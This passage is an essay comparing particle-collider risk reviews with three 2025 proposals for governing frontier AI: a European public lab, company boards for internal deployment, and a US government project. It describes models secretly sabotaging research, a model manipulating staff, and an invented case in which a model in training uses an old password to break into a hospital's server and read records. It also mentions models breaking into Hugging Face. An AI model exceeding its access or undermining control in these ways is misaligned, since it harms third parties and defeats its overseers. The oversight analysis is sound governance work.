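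Some people at both laboratories discussed a standard called the "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Kent put that natural risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He found the test unconvincing because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Much the same objection applies to AI companies that excuse a risk by pointing to their rivals.

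### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent's careful paper about other people's mistakes originally gave Brookhaven's first, most cautious limit as one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. Johnson, a law professor, couldn't reproduce the number and wrote to Kent, who corrected it in 2015. The error didn't affect Kent's argument, but it had lasted more than a decade.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such errors do to a very small probability. A safety report gives the chance of disaster on the condition that its argument is sound. The full chance is

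P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The first term is the risk if the argument holds, and the second is the risk if it doesn't, each weighted by how likely that case is.

As an illustration, suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if it is. Then

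P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. With six billion people at stake, expected deaths rise from about six to about 600. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Putting that number into the example still gives about one in ten million.

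A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion a year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years.

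A second argument can reduce the danger much more than extra precision can. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that chance to about one in 10,000, by the formula for two reviewers given earlier. Physicists who use the same theory in both arguments may therefore gain far less than they expect.

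Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't end the world, but no known mechanism links the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. For AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A small chance of error barely changes the total if a company already admits to a 10% risk, but it matters a great deal if the company's safety case puts the risk at one in a million.

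### Whether outsiders could have helped

The physicists have good replies. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepted that the flaws he found did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets, which the Brookhaven panel considered sufficient by itself. The 2008 argument is stronger still, because it relies on stars that astronomers have observed and is needed only if other arguments fail. Ord and colleagues praised this layered structure but thought the report should not be the final word, partly because nobody had justified an estimate of the risk if the argument failed. Physicists could reasonably say that this risk is extremely low, since a disaster would require several other unlikely things to be true.

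Outside ethicists could not have checked any of this, since questions such as whether a white dwarf would stop a black hole require astrophysicists. A "red team" that tries to demonstrate a danger, as Ord and colleagues suggested, would have been a better way to find technical errors. The colliders' safe operation since then doesn't settle the dispute, because they would probably have run without disaster even if the risk had been one in 10,000.

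However, answering the question Kent raised about RHIC required only multiplication, and a lawyer caught the mistake in his figures. A risk specialist or an ethicist on the 1999 panel could have asked how small the chance of disaster had to be, and why, before Brookhaven told the public that the margin was comfortable. The CERN panels avoided that question by concluding that there was no danger at all.

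Physicists should estimate the risk, but they should not set the limit on acceptable risk alone, because they gain the most from an experiment that endangers everyone. Kent wanted society to agree on limits well before anyone proposed a risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. Johnson would let American courts hear challenges to such experiments, because agencies tend to misjudge the risks they create and nobody could be compensated if the world were destroyed. The CERN Council had more political authority than either laboratory's physicists, but it asked its advisers only for their opinion of the report's conclusions. It also represented only CERN's member states, a small part of the population at risk.

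Setting a number in advance would have been harder than Kent suggests. If an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, meeting his limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year requires the risk to be below 10⁻¹² even when the argument fails. Probably no one could demonstrate that, so the limit might have stopped both colliders even though nearly every expert thought them safe. A public body could instead have required several separate arguments, a hostile review and a slow start. Ellis and colleagues noted that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of a basic assumption behind the strangelet argument. Physicists would have to design such a test, but the public body could decide whether the collider should wait for the result.

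## Three proposals that pair a technical body with a wider board

Nobody had set up a public body to judge collider risks before the laboratories had to answer for them. Three proposals from 2025 would decide in advance who judges the risks of AI: one for a European public laboratory, one for private companies and one for a US government project. In each, specialists would assess the risks and a board would make the largest decisions. Only the European board would clearly include a wider group than the experts advising it, because its members would represent countries. The other two boards would consist mostly of specialists.

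### A laboratory governed by its member countries

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants European countries to share an AI laboratory as they share CERN's colliders. Its *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025) proposes a public institution that would work on making general-purpose AI trustworthy and might eventually build the world's most advanced models. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join EU countries as founders. An earlier paper, *CERN for AI* (2024) by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

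The countries would govern the laboratory through a Member Representative Board. Each would nominate one political representative, subject to a supermajority vote, and the European Commission might hold an extra seat to break ties. Voting power would depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint and could replace the Executive Director. It would also choose the first members of two expert boards and approve major decisions about scaling up programmes or spreading the technology.

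The Scaling & Deployment Board is the plan's technical committee. Its independent specialists would help management write a safety framework, audit how well staff follow it, and advise management and the countries on scaling and release. The countries would appoint the board's members at staggered intervals.

The Mission Alignment Board comes closer to an ethics board. It would audit the institution's most strategic choices, publish parts of those audits without interference from management, and advise on which research to start. Its members would propose their own successors for the countries to approve. CFG assigns it "scientific and ethical oversight" but doesn't reserve a seat for an ethicist or for anyone the technology might harm.

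Neither expert board would have a veto. The Executive Director would choose the other directors and make the final decision on internal matters. The expert boards would report directly to the countries, so they could bypass the director to raise a complaint, but CFG proposes no procedure or deadline for resolving one.

The Mission Alignment Board would also draft a plan listing the developments that should trigger tighter oversight. Listing them in advance is sensible, as OpenAI's late rules for Astra showed. But in one passage CFG requires both the countries and the Executive Director to approve the plan, which would let the director block limits on the director's own power.

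### Two bodies for models that companies use themselves

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) deals with models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. Most of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research.

The paper focuses on two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could sabotage research on its successors, and a few people with sole access to a very capable model could use it to seize power.

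One proposal calls for an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff, which would test each model before colleagues could use it, restrict access according to the results, and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide which staff, if any, may use the model and for what. The board could demand more tests or consult outside experts, and the team could not grant access until the board agreed. Afterwards, the board could review usage daily, check permissions after near misses, and have software lock out anyone who broke the rules.

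The company would appoint independent experts to this board. Stix and colleagues prefer them to employees because they have fewer conflicts of interest. If models became a national security concern, officials from government agencies could fill the seats instead.

Because the team answers to the board, the board would prevail in a dispute between them, but it is unclear who would prevail in a dispute between the board and the chief executive. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board is only as strong as its protection against being overruled or disbanded. They cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned days later. Their proposal gives the board the final say through an internal company document, which a company could presumably rewrite.

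### A board with legal power over a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could develop AGI more safely if it took over development. The paper takes no position on whether the government should take over.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts and give it the power to approve or refuse the training of larger models and their use in research. The closest precedent for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would make binding decisions.

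Developers would need the board's approval before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and each time they gave a model access to more systems or data. The board would set the highest acceptable risk and approve limits on how much authority staff may hand to AI researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard cap on how much AI may speed up the work, because a project moving 30 times as fast could need 30 times as many hours of human checking.

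Several specialised teams would support the project:

- A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe before every step.
- An internal audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work.
- A geopolitics division would track rivals, mainly China, and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup from inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
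- A verification project, probably in a national laboratory, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to a treaty limiting AI.

The risk monitoring team would separate risk assessment from risk management more fully than the National Research Council recommended in 1983. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that people in separate teams may talk less, and suggests weekly meetings. The argument for separation is that somebody should do nothing but estimate risk, because the stakes are so high and rivalry between countries is so likely to distort people's judgement.

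An employee who thought a decision was unsafe could take it to a panel of three people, ideally all from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them, and could appeal. This is the only dispute process that any of the three proposals describes in detail.

### Whether to restart the training run

The following example is invented, although OpenAI faced a similar choice in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face.

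A model is halfway through a three-month training run when it finds an old password and uses it to enter a server it is not allowed to access. The server belongs to a hospital group that rents space in the same data centre. The model reads some appointment records and changes nothing. An engineer notices, and the run stops. Other staff already use an earlier version of the model to write code.

The engineers cancel the password and ask to resume. They estimate a 2% chance of another break-in during the remaining six weeks. Rebuilding the model's isolation from scratch would reduce that to 0.5% but take a month. Specialists can check both estimates. Nobody has asked the hospital, though, and somebody still has to decide whether saving a month is worth the extra risk to its patients.

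| | CERN for AI | Company design | US government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the facts | Management and probably the Scaling & Deployment Board; the countries get quarterly reports | The Internal Deployment Team, then the overseeing board | Audit and risk teams within about an hour; the board and a senior official hours later, if the threat is credible |
| Who estimates the risk | No answer; probably the Director of Security with the Scaling & Deployment Board | The Internal Deployment Team | The risk monitoring team |
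| Who judges it acceptable | The Executive Director, or the countries if the decision counts as major | The overseeing board for staff use; no answer for training | The board |
| Who can stop the work | The Executive Director; no clear answer for the countries | The overseeing board for staff use; no answer for training | Any technical employee at first, then the board; also the president |
| What happens if they disagree | No answer | The board outranks the team; no answer if the company overrules the board | Training stays paused unless a supermajority of the board votes to resume |

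In the European laboratory, who decides whether to restart the model depends on whether the decision counts as routine or major. If it is routine, the Executive Director decides, and the countries may not learn of the break-in until the run has finished. If it is major, the countries need a weighted supermajority, but CFG doesn't specify whether the votes are needed to resume the run or to stop it. A deadlock would keep the model switched off in the first case and let it run in the second. The laboratory's safety framework could settle this with a short rule.

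The company design has an odder gap. The overseeing board controls what staff may use, so it could take the earlier version away from the programmers while the newer version, which broke into the server, went back to training. As a fallback, Stix and colleagues propose a disaster plan that would take effect if an incident undermined a model's safety case. Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan and could investigate the cause and request remedies. But the company would write the safety case before internal use, so a model still in training might not have one. This is more a limit of scope than a mistake, since the paper is about internal use. A company could close the gap by requiring the board's approval for any training run in which a model can act on other systems.

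Hastings-Woodhouse's design covers every question in the table. To halt a run, an engineer asks a designated senior colleague, and nobody else needs to agree. That colleague does not talk to the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The engineer justifies the halt to the audit and risk teams within about an hour, and longer pauses need more senior approval. Before the run can restart, the technical team must present a safety case with an emergency plan, and the board must approve it by a supermajority.

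Even so, the hospital would get little attention. The board's job is to prevent catastrophes, so it would treat the break-in as a sign that the model might escape control. Whether patients should bear a small privacy risk would be outside its main expertise, and no other body in the project is responsible for that question.

### Slow decisions

All three proposals anticipate the objection that their boards would slow the work down. CFG would keep the countries out of daily management, and warns that added bureaucracy damaged DARPA, the American military research agency on which it partly bases the laboratory. Stix and colleagues would require extra safeguards only when tests show that a model has crossed a preset threshold. Both measures should keep ordinary work moving, but in a case like the break-in, people would argue about whether the decision was major or whether the model had crossed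 the threshold.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal makes a run quick to stop and slow to restart. Acting quickly in an emergency seems achievable. In its first year, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A nervous employee or a saboteur could abuse the right to halt a run, but the need for senior approval would limit how long the disruption lasted. A more cautious version would only let staff request a pause, and the audit or risk team would have to consider the request quickly.

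The delay would come in restarting. Suppose the board has five members and needs four votes to resume, and each member independently has a 30% chance of misjudging the case. (The paper doesn't specify either number.) If restarting is dangerous, the board wrongly allows it about 3% of the time, compared with 16% under a simple majority. If restarting is safe, the board wrongly refuses about 47% of the time, compared with 16% under a simple majority. The stricter rule is worth the delay if a wrong restart could do irreversible harm, but it would waste a lot of time if the danger were smaller.

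Hastings-Woodhouse openly accepts the delay. It may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it, so a project that followed the rules strictly would probably have to pause. A government that had taken over AI development to beat China would find a pause very hard to accept.

### Secrecy and lay members

American biosafety committees must reserve seats for members of the community, but none of the three AI designs does. CFG's comes closest because it includes government representatives, who are usually not technical experts and who answer indirectly to voters.

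CFG wants secrecy to be the exception and would treat hiding information without a security reason as possible grounds for ending a programme. It also wants the laboratory to disclose what its models can do while they are still in training. But programmes with dangerous potential would move into a secure tier that has very few outside partners and excludes countries with partial membership, so the public would learn the least about the programmes that are most likely to affect it.

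Stix and colleagues propose that a company give the public only an outline of how it governs internal use, including who sits on the overseeing board, because more detail could encourage competitors to race. Outside experts who test the models would sign non-disclosure agreements. The worry about racing is reasonable, but such agreements discouraged some advocates from joining Axon's ethics board, and a community representative who can't discuss a case with the community can't represent it well.

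Hastings-Woodhouse was more worried about governments ignoring experts. In 1945 four physicists advised the American committee on the use of the atomic bomb but had no vote, and many of their colleagues on the Manhattan Project disagreed with the advice. The AGI board's experts would have full votes. The public might still learn something from the Defense Department's inspector general, whose reports to Congress are published with sensitive parts removed. A lay member with a security clearance could fit both arrangements, but Hastings-Woodhouse did not propose one.

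### Experts from a small circle

The government project would look for board members at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI. Hastings-Woodhouse has a good reason for not simply choosing prominent machine learning researchers, since most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. But people who knew those ideas tended to rate the risk higher, so choosing members for this knowledge would tend to produce a more worried board. Its members may well be right to worry, but a company or a president who wanted to go faster would call the board biased.

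Evaluators and AI companies have become more closely tied since 2025, now that METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies. Their staff can learn things that no outsider could, but they may also have to judge companies that their next project depends on.

Shared training also weakens the voting rule. If all five members always made the same mistakes, they would allow a dangerous restart 30% of the time whether the rule required three votes or four. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adding people who have tested defence technology, which should help because they learned to spot failures in a different field.

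CFG's Mission Alignment Board has a related problem, because its members propose their own successors and will probably favor people like themselves. CFG guards against this by requiring the countries to approve each choice. In the company design, the firm under review makes the appointments, and Stix and colleagues ask for independent experts but propose no other limit on its choice.

### Governments that both pay and oversee

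CFG recognises that countries might use their votes to favour their own industries. It would therefore limit countries to decisions on high-level strategy, as the European Space Agency does, and give them independent advisers. Weighting votes by investment weakens these safeguards. If ten countries divided half of the voting power equally and half according to their contributions, a country that paid half the budget would hold 30% of the votes. With any one ally it would have at least 35%, enough to block a two-thirds majority. If stopping the invented training run required such a majority, the country with the most money at stake would need only one ally to keep it going. CFG also gives the countries' board no formal external overseer, and relies on the board's duty to serve the countries' citizens.

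The conflict is sharper in the American project, where the government would own the models, want them for military advantage and appoint the people who judge their safety. The new national body for pathogen research has a similar conflict. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce the problem by limiting the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, but admits that the two are hard to separate, because fear of a rival could change how much risk members tolerate. Legal powers from Congress and seats for both parties would give the board some independence from the president. The president could halt training unilaterally, but the paper leaves open whether a president could remove members who refused to restart it.

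Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could give a government information about its models in exchange for energy supplies and protection against spies. Governments don't fund the companies in this design, but the exchange would give officials a stake in a company's success. Officials on the overseeing board could also stop a company's insiders from using a secret model to seize power, though they would be much less useful if the people seeking power were in the government.

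### What anyone has adopted

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have adopted any of the designs in full. The closest match to CFG's laboratory is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI). The Élysée, the French president's office, presented it as a public-private initiative on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), seven countries are taking part, and the nonprofit laboratory will combine publicly provided computing time with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and reports that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

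That is roughly a thirtieth of the budget CFG thought necessary. The large private share could also make it harder to follow CFG's principle that companies should advise such a laboratory but not govern it. EFAI opens in a few months, and its founders could still add an independent safety board before then.

Earlier European plans had disappointed supporters of a CERN for AI. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argued that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of one. CFG urged the Commission to give RAISE, its programme for AI in science, institutional independence. The difficulty is partly political. When the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a different institute, a Commission source told Science|Business that EU countries would struggle to agree on a central site because AI is so sensitive.

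Companies have moved part of the way towards Stix and colleagues' proposal. OpenAI, for example, now reviews models before its staff use them. But none of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has given a board of outside experts the final decision on internal use.

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes has nothing to oversee, since private companies still build America's frontier models. But the board's emergency rule doesn't depend on a government project, so OpenAI could let any engineer use its central stop control without waiting for Congress.
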